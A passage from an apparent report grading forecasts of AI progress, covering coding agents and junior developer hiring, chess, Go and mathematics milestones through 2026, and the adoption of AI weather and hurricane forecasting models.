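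Quality is harder to measure than output. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its engineers know how to get good work from Claude. Data from ordinary companies look worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than their output. The records can't prove that AI caused the extra bugs, since companies changed other things in the same period, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI simply multiplied productivity.

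### Programmers' jobs

If AI replaces programmers, beginners are likely to be affected first, because companies usually give them the small, well-specified tasks that agents do best. People with up to one year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies in both 2019 and 2023. By late 2025 their share had fallen to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. These figures cover all hires, including people who don't write code, so they don't show how many programming jobs beginners lost.

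Economists at Stanford University found a similar pattern in records from the payroll company ADP. In July 2025 the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its peak in late 2022, while the number of older developers had not fallen in the same way.

The decline among young developers may have other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then found they had too many staff. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made investors less willing to fund growth. Both would hurt young people most, since companies usually stop hiring before they dismiss experienced staff. These explanations also fit the start of the decline better, because it began more than two years before Claude Code existed.

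The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing jobs within the same company, where everyone faces the same interest rates. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI still did worse than those in other jobs. But a company that cuts its software projects will hire fewer junior developers but just as many junior receptionists, so the comparison can't fully remove the effect of over-hiring. AI probably accounts for some of the fall in junior hiring, and more of it since 2025, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

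The forecasters on the institute's panel also disagreed about the causes. Some thought companies would replace beginners with AI and contractors, while others pointed to the wider economy. The median expert expected the share of beginners to stay near 7% until 2040, and the median superforecaster expected it to recover to 10%.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes "computer programmers", who mostly turn other people's specifications into code, from "software developers", who also design the software. It has projected that over the decade to 2034 the number of programmers will fall by 6%, while the number of developers and testers will rise by 15%. This matches Amodei's list of what would remain for people and is the opposite of what Mostaque predicted.

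### Why programmers adopted AI faster than cities adopted robotaxis

Robotaxis probably still provide under 1% of American ride-hailing trips, six years after Waymo opened its service to the public. By contrast, in mid-2026, little more than a year after Anthropic released Claude Code, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at least weekly and 68% used them daily (JetBrains figures in Bogdanov, *AI Coding Agents*). Companies spent an estimated $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*).

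The main reason is that most programming errors do little harm if someone catches them in time. Programmers test code before they release it and keep earlier versions, so they can throw away a bad attempt and lose only a few minutes. A collision can't be undone, so a driverless car has to be much more reliable than a coding agent before it is useful. On Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, as judged by another Claude model, up from 26% six months earlier. Even the higher rate would be far too low for a driverless taxi completing trips.

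Tests also help companies build better models. A program usually passes or fails its tests within minutes, so a company can have a model attempt millions of tasks and reward the attempts that pass. Evidence about a driverless car's rare failures takes far longer to collect.

Coding agents also spread faster than driverless cars. A developer can install a new agent in minutes and get a better model the day it comes out, while Waymo has to buy cars and prepare each city. Most companies don't need a regulator's approval to adopt an agent. The share of JetBrains' survey respondents using Codex, OpenAI's agent, rose from 3% in January 2026 to 16% by the summer.

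Finally, the people who build coding agents are programmers. They notice when the tool fails in their own work, know what a good result looks like and can fix the tool the same day. Hinton, by contrast, had to imagine what a radiologist does. But this closeness can also mislead a forecaster. Amodei was surrounded by people who had early access to the best models, wanted them to work and could change how they worked to use them. Adoption at Anthropic was a poor guide to how quickly a bank with thirty-year-old software would adopt the tools, and his forecast makes most sense as a description of his own company's near future. In 2026 he told Patel that AI in general had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, but that he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

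### What still needs a programmer

Review is now the most visible limit. An agent can write a thousand lines while an engineer reads fifty, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck at the company. It now has Claude check every proposed change first. When Anthropic ran this check on past code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, leaving the rest for people to find.

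Somebody also has to decide what the software should do, because a program written from a vague request can pass every test and still solve the wrong problem. In METR's first trial, developers complained that AI didn't know the unwritten rules of their projects. Anthropic finds that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them.

Security flaws are harder to catch than ordinary bugs, since a program can work correctly for every honest user and still let an attacker in. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. The shortage then moved from people who could find flaws to people who could repair them fast enough.

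People also remain responsible for the code. Google's 75% figure covers code that its engineers approved, so an employee answers for each change even when AI wrote all of it. Engineers can save time by approving code they don't understand, but this gives up most of the protection that review provides.

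## Chess, Go and mathematics: from forecasts too early to forecasts too late

Coding agents spread quickly partly because programmers can test what an agent produces. Answers in chess, Go and mathematics are even easier to check, yet forecasters in the 1950s expected AI to succeed in these fields decades too early, and from about 2014 many forecasters expected it years or decades too late.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

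*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a speech that Herbert Simon gave in November 1957 to a society of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan the work of businesses and armies. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Critics would find aesthetic value in music written by a computer, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

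Simon and Newell had some evidence for their forecast. They and a colleague had written a program that proved theorems, and other researchers had programs that played fair checkers or told the letter A from O. For chess, they could say only that several programs could handle the rudiments of the game. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were still very few. One chess player, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled reading about the chess program behind the forecast and laughing "because I knew too much about chess".

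In 1967, the forecast's deadline, the best program played like an ordinary amateur. The next year the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, so Simon and Newell's forecast was 30 years too early. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer of the 1960s could.

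It is harder to say when the forecast about a theorem came true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians outside that specialty would have called it important. If that proof counts, the forecast came true 29 years late. If the theorem has to matter to mathematicians in general, and the computer has to find the main idea, the first clear cases date from 2026, 59 years late. A stricter reading could put the date later still, since "discover" may mean that the computer also has to come up with the question.

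### Go

Deep Blue's method did not carry over to Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so a computer can't look far ahead by trying every sequence of moves. It is also hard to write a rule for judging which side is winning.

In March 2014 the Go program Crazy Stone beat a Japanese professional, but only with a head start of four stones. Two months later its programmer, Rémi Coulom, told Wired that a computer might beat a top player on equal terms in about ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, noted that Go programs were improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Opinion had hardly changed by the end of 2015. When the AI company DeepMind described its program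 AlphaGo in *Nature* in January 2016, it said that victory over a professional had been thought at least ten years away.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Coulom had estimated 22 months earlier that this would take ten years. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so its search could ignore most of the board. It first learned from games between strong human players and then improved by playing itself. Bostrom's extrapolation was reasonable for the programs of 2014, but AlphaGo worked differently. Simon and Newell had made nearly the opposite mistake. They had hardly any trend to extrapolate and assumed that progress would be fast.

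### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the best secondary-school students, with up to six from each country. They get six problems over two days, four and a half hours a day, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, 42 in total, and roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. The problems need no university mathematics, but they are new each year and usually require an idea beyond the standard methods.

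In July 2025 AI reached the gold standard. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Forecasters in a 2022 tournament had thought this very unlikely by then. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. Their Brier scores on this one question would be

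(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

where 1 is the worst possible score and someone who had said 50% would get 0.25. One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is poor, because events with a true chance of 2.3% do happen about once in 43 times.

Not every forecast about mathematics was too cautious. AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent public predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and marked only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four it marked as misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Dario Amodei's about code.

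In 2025, all the AI systems failed on the sixth problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad, usually the hardest. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, reports that several systems scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. In January, the blog's author had given AI about an 80% chance of solving that year's hardest problem. The author had also given it about a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch in 2026 that a top journal could publish. By August, the author thought AI had already produced mathematics good enough for such a paper, though perhaps not good enough writing.

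### Research mathematics in 2026

Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, research problems may have no known solution. In early 2025 many mathematicians thought AI was far from solving important ones. That March, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would still be unable to write number theory papers by itself as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt staked $750 against $250, so he presumably thought AI had less than a 25% chance of success.

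Litt conceded the bet in August 2026. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, no AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. He had assumed that AI would need most of the skills a human mathematician uses. It turned out to lack many of them but to make up for this with other strengths, such as its enormous knowledge of the literature.

Litt had seen AI models produce a run of results that summer. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements with many more pairs. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved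 a longstanding math problem* recounts. The conjecture gave a simple test for whether a transformation built from polynomials can be undone by another one, and Alpöge's counterexample passes the test but can't be undone.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one before OpenAI's announcement. The question was whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with the speed of a smoothly moving fluid becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is enough to settle the official problem.

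About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model found the proof together in 88 hours. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, wrote the prompts, moved agents from other problems to this one and passed useful ideas between groups. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

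OpenAI started the work after hearing rumours about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. The pair had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that nobody had looked at their work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to prove a stronger result, that the equations can break down with no outside force.

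The same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. About 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that number is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that for any number *x*, the error stays close to or below √*x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion.

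Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of an ordinary paper he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

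The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library, not an easier statement with the same name. Several independently written programs then checked the logic.

Three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. It also reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium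 problem by the end of 2026.

### How to score the Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, the experts' median was 60% (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

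The panel may not have underestimated AI as badly as it seems, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. A qualifying outlet must first publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must accept it. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026, seven years passed between publication and the award.

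Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who predicted the robotaxi share, read these rules before answering. For a "yes" by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, so he put that probability at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030. His scores depend heavily on which date counts:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if the September 2026 proof counts at once | Brier score if the institute's decision comes after the deadline |
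|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| LEAP experts, by 2030 | 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Mayland's forecast for 2027 was almost perfect as an answer to the question, although it was badly wrong about the event itself. He deserves the good score because he was answering the question. As he told the Forecasting Research Institute, the low figures for 2030 may also partly reflect the rules. Nobody can now work out how much of the panel's 80% for "no" came from doubts about AI rather than about the paperwork.

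The 2030 question is still open. A journal would have to publish the Navier–Stokes proof by the end of 2028, and the institute would then have to decide as soon as the two years were up. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The Riemann proof may take longer, because 17 million lines of code are hard to referee. People could also dispute how much AI contributed. If AI only assisted, five specialists would have to agree that its part was original and important and that people probably couldn't have done it without AI.

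Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, its median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part. The Riemann proof clearly fails the independence rule because Alpöge guided the work for months, and whether OpenAI's agents meet it is arguable because staff were moving them around. In November 2025, a larger group on Metaculus gave a 38% chance of "yes" on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). That question asks whether AI will solve the next problem before people do, so a forecaster could have answered "yes" and still expected to wait until the 2030s.

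The most accurate date came from a company executive. At the beginning of 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI announced its solution about 20 months later. Hassabis named the wrong company, but his date was only about two months off, far closer than the forecasts of driverless-car executives. Mayland gave his remark more weight than any other evidence and arrived at a probability twice the panel's.

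Most forecasters expected AI to take longer to solve problems like these than it did. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would solve one by about 2050. A single solution in 2026 would have been weak evidence against that forecast. Two solutions in eleven weeks are stronger evidence, but not twice as strong, because both relied on the same recent generation of models.

### Why AI advanced so quickly in these fields

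The most important reason is that a computer can tell whether an answer is right. The rules of chess and Go settle who has won, and Lean settles whether a proof is valid. A company can therefore run a huge number of attempts and keep only the successes. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of working and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 works is

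1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A search for a proof needs only one successful attempt, whereas a driverless car that completed 1% of its trips would be useless, however many trips it made. Real attempts at a proof are not independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but OpenAI's 10,000 agents still had much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Their failures wasted only computing time, though that time cost millions of dollars.

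The same checks let companies generate practice material automatically. AlphaGo could play more games against itself in a few weeks than a person could in many lifetimes. Models can practise on mathematical problems as they do on code, by learning from the attempts that pass.

A proof also needs no customers, permits or insurance. A radiology tool that reads a scan correctly must still get past a regulator and a hospital's lawyers before it helps anyone, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was settled as soon as people had checked the code. In this kind of mathematics, forecasters have almost no adoption delay to estimate.

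A forecaster can't tell from these advantages when progress will start. Chess was just as easy to check in 1957, and nobody regulated it, but Simon and Newell were wrong by 30 years because the computers were too slow. The advantages began to matter more once neural networks could learn from the checked answers and companies had the computing power to train them. A forecaster in 2014 or 2022 had to notice this change, and a long record of slow progress was little help in doing so.

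How hard people find a task was another poor guide to AI progress. Mayland worried that he might overrate the Millennium problems because people find them so hard. The forecasts in Planned Obsolescence support that concern. By August 2026 AI was well ahead of them in mathematics but nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Planned Obsolescence adds that milestones that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so a list of them will make AI look more capable in general than it is.

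### How far mathematicians' work has changed

Most of the evidence about ordinary research comes from mathematicians' own accounts. Avigad (2026) writes in *The Future of Mathematics* that mathematicians usually try to solve a problem, make up an easier version if it proves too hard, and then vary that version. He writes that AI now makes it easy to generate results that would have made respectable papers a year earlier. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt.

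Litt, however, said in August that the high-quality work AI could do was "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. They also choose questions, invent concepts, explain ideas and teach. Avigad pointed out, before the Riemann proof, that AI had solved open problems mainly by combining existing techniques. The Riemann proof seems to draw on a large part of modern number theory. It may also contain new ideas, but nobody yet understands it well enough to know.

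Some critics deny that AI has really solved these problems. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a real solution must be both logical, so that a machine can check it, and intelligible, so that people can understand it and build on it. They say that OpenAI had so far provided only an answer. This describes well what mathematicians want, but it is a strange use of the word "solved", because a correct published proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still prove it even if nobody but its author could follow the argument.

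Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, explains that universities could reward people for proofs because a proof used to be good evidence that its author understood something. Because AI breaks that link, he wants mathematicians to get similar credit for explaining why a result is true. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. He also noted that the answer would hardly affect practical work with fluids, such as weather prediction, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience how well their methods work.

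Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison is only partly reassuring. Professional chess survived because spectators want to watch people play, but mathematicians have no such audience, and a machine can supply new theorems, one of the main things they produce. However, mathematicians are also the people best able to use that machine. Litt thinks this could begin a period of great growth if universities and funders adapt.

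By the end of 2026, AI had passed the hardest tests in mathematics and made one common kind of research paper much easier to produce. Nobody has shown a matching change in how many mathematicians universities employ, and it would be early to expect one, since Litt conceded his bet only that August. For now, AI has also given mathematicians more to read. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the November Navier–Stokes proof still needs a proper write-up and that people will need some time to digest the Riemann proof.

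AI is also helping people check proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, several readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument and had told Vakil about them.

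## Weather forecasting: a field that adopted AI sooner than its experts expected

AI also beat expectations in weather forecasting. Unlike in mathematics, public agencies had to decide whether to trust AI with forecasts that people act on. The first AI models to rival the best conventional ones appeared in late 2022, and by the summer of 2025 two of the world's leading forecasting centres were using AI models every day.

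### Two ways to calculate the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell. A supercomputer then solves the equations of physics to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes, repeating this until it reaches the forecast day. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that a learned model starts from the same kind of estimate but does not solve those equations. Its developers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours later. The network then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Training takes a lot of computing, but a finished model is fast. Google DeepMind's produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on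 one specialised chip.

### What experts expected from 2018 to 2021

In 2018 two scientists at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that runs one of the best physical models, published an early paper on forecasting with neural networks. *WeatherBench* (2020), which gave researchers a shared dataset for comparing their attempts, still treated it as an open question whether deep learning could predict the weather. In 2021 Schultz and colleagues put the question in a title, *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*

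The closest thing to a dated forecast is a ten-year plan from January 2021, ECMWF's *Machine learning at ECMWF*. It set 13 milestones up to 2025, mostly for hardware, training courses and datasets. The 2025 milestone was to use machine learning to speed up at least two parts of the conventional model. ECMWF hoped that by 2031 machine learning would be "fully integrated" into forecasting and would have improved predictions in many areas. The plan gave no dates for scientific advances, because "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs".

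One row in an appendix of at least 25 projects covered neural networks that produce the whole forecast. The project's next step was to try a different kind of grid, and the approach wasn't among the areas ECMWF thought most promising for daily use within three years.

The plan set no date for such a model, and its vision for 2031 may well come true, so it can't be scored as wrong. But it shows that ECMWF expected machine learning to help the physical model rather than compete with it. A later review, *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* (2023), calls the rise of deep learning "quick and unexpected" and recalls that experts had commonly thought forecasting more than a few days ahead was too hard for it and the physical models were too strong. This recollection would be weak evidence alone because it was written after the event, but it fits the priorities ECMWF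 wrote down beforehand. The experts hadn't named a year, so we can't calculate how many years early the models came.

### From research to daily forecasts

The Chinese company Huawei released Pangu-Weather in November 2022, and Google DeepMind released GraphCast a month later. The review found that such models forecast about as well as the best physical models, but were less reliable on intensity, especially further ahead. Lang and Magnusson (2025) write in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that such models match or exceed physical ones.

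ECMWF soon began running several models developed elsewhere. In October 2023 it also began running its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), four times a day as a public test, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The 2021 plan had aimed to have five machine-learning applications in daily use by the end of 2023, and by then ECMWF was already testing a complete AI forecast.

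ECMWF began running and supporting AIFS as a regular service on 25 February 2025. In the University of Reading's *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational* (2025), the meteorologist Andrew Charlton-Perez called it the first AI model to enter operations at a major centre. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS beat physical models on many measures by up to 20% and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In July ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF still runs its physical model alongside both.

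### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) started using AI models in late June 2025. Every six hours during a storm, its specialists forecast the storm's track (where its centre will go) and strength (its highest sustained wind) up to five days ahead. After the season, they compare each forecast with what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the Atlantic results, with track errors in nautical miles and strength errors in knots.

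| Forecast | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Strength, 1 day | Strength, 3 days | Strength, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC's official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HAFS-A (US regional hurricane model) | 45.1 | 107.1 | 180.2 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| ECMWF's physical model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
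| GFS (US global physical model) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |

DeepMind's track error at three days was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, even though the specialists who made it could consult DeepMind's model. At five days the two errors were about equal, but that comparison used only 59 forecasts from a handful of storms. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's five-day track error was 22% smaller than the official one, but the specialists predicted storm strength more accurately.

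Wallace Hogsett of the NHC told the National Weather Service that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. That may hold over many years, but the 2025 figures show it wasn't true of the accuracy of track forecasts that year.

AI probably improved the official forecast too. In 2025 GFS had its largest five-day track error in 20 years, according to WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The NHC usually has a bad year when GFS does, yet the official track errors were below their five-year average, and the broadcaster credits DeepMind. But the improvement began before AI models entered operations. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) shows that the NHC's Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every range in 2024. The NHC broke none of those records in 2025.

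In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a test of its model on storms from 2023 and 2024. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that would normally take about a decade. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) covers the model's live use in the 2026 season. Through 6 September, its track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30% at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength matched the official ones. These figures must come mostly from Pacific storms, because the Atlantic did not have its first hurricane of the year until October.

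That hurricane, Isaias, hit Florida near Destin. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength more accurately.

### Why forecasters adopted AI quickly

Developers could train their models on ERA5, an enormous, consistent record of the world's weather that ECMWF had already compiled from decades of observations and that anyone can download for free. Huawei and DeepMind could therefore start with a publicly funded dataset, whereas a company that wants its AI to read medical scans has to negotiate with hospitals for data.

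The weather also gives forecasters daily feedback, and they already had agreed ways to use it. The NHC scores a model by its skill, the percentage by which its error *e* is smaller than the error *b* of a simple baseline that knows only the storm's recent movement and how past storms behaved:

skill = 100 × (*b* − *e*) / *b*

For three-day forecasts in 2025, the baseline's average track error was 293.5 nautical miles and DeepMind's was 66.5. DeepMind's skill, the percentage by which its error was lower than the baseline's, was therefore 77%, compared with 72% for the official forecast. A new model could be shown to be useful within one season, using the same storms as the other forecasts.

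Only a few experts had to be convinced, and no hospital board or insurer had to approve. Hurricane specialists already compared a dozen or more models for every forecast and knew that each had weaknesses. They tested the AI models in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 the NHC added DeepMind's to some of the blends, or "consensus aids", that its specialists rely on, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

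Finally, forecasters could add an AI model without giving anything up. The physical models kept running, so a specialist who distrusted an AI forecast could ignore it. A new model can even help when it is no better than the old ones, as long as it makes different mistakes. If two models have the same typical error *e*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of

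*e* × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

If the errors of two similar physical models had a correlation of 0.9, as they might, averaging the models would cut the error by only about 3%. With a correlation of 0.5, the cut would be 13%. These correlations are invented, but Hogsett gives the same reason for using both kinds of model. A driverless car can't average its steering with a human's, and a second car that would have made a different mistake doesn't help the passenger.

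### Limits of the AI models

The AI models still depend on the physical ones. ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5, which it built with its physical model, and each new AIFS forecast starts from that model's estimate of the current weather. Satellites, balloons and ground stations leave large gaps, which ECMWF fills by combining their observations with a recent forecast from the physical model. Researchers hope to remove this dependence by training models that work directly from observations.

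Forecasting storm strength has been the clearest weakness. In 2025 AIFS underestimated the wind speeds of tropical cyclones by an average of almost 29 knots, according to Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. They attribute the error to a grid too coarse to show the storm's core and a training method that smooths out extremes.

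A small example shows how this smoothing happens. Suppose a storm with 100-knot winds is equally likely to be in either of two neighbouring cells, and the cell without the storm will have 40-knot winds. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict 70 knots in both. That is the best single guess for each cell, but it describes a much weaker storm than the real one. An ensemble can avoid this by putting the storm in one cell in some scenarios and in the other in the rest.

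DeepMind's model uses cells of about the same size, 28 kilometres across, and matches the official forecast on strength, so a coarse grid can't fully explain poor forecasts of storm strength. DeepMind also trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 storms. The company says it doesn't fully understand why the model does so well at this resolution. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second AI system to correct AIFS, and it cut the average underestimate to about 2 knots in tests on 2025 storms. The problem isn't limited to AI, since ECMWF's physical model forecast strength less accurately than GFS in 2025.

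Errors in forecasting rare extremes are harder to fix. A learned model has no example of a storm stronger than any on record, whereas a physics-based model can still apply the laws of physics to one. Even after the correction, AIFS had an average error of about 23 knots for storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, and every system in the comparison underestimated the peak of some of these storms. AI models can still predict some extremes. In October 2025, DeepMind's model forecast that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica, which helped the NHC warn the island early.

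The quality of the records also varies around the world. A referee for Alet and colleagues' *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the paper behind DeepMind's August results, asked whether a model trained largely on well-observed Atlantic storms might go wrong in the Indian Ocean. The referee thought the work could fundamentally change routine forecasting but warned against giving the impression of a "solved problem".

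### A better tool in a largely unchanged service

Human forecasters still write the official forecast and issue the warnings, and they do work that accuracy scores don't measure. Models can shift a storm's predicted path sharply from one run to the next. DeepMind's did so before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, even though it had the lowest average error for that storm. The NHC moves its forecast more gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy, because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. Its specialists also study live data from aircraft and satellites, and translate the forecast into local dangers such as flooding. Asked whether AI will replace them, Hogsett answers with "a resounding 'no'". He has an interest in saying so, but nothing in the 2025 or 2026 seasons contradicts him.

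The public still gets largely the same kinds of warning from the same agencies, but AI has given those agencies better information about where a storm will go. An AI forecast takes far less computing power than one from a physical model, but ECMWF still pays to run both, so the service is not yet much cheaper.

Model development has changed more. DeepMind, a technology company, built a model that predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than any other in its first season of use. The meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros that most designers of such models are software engineers. They can update a model within months or even weeks, whereas agencies update physical models once a year at best. The NHC now relies partly on a private company's work, although DeepMind released the code and the trained model in August 2026, so other forecasters can run it.

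## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

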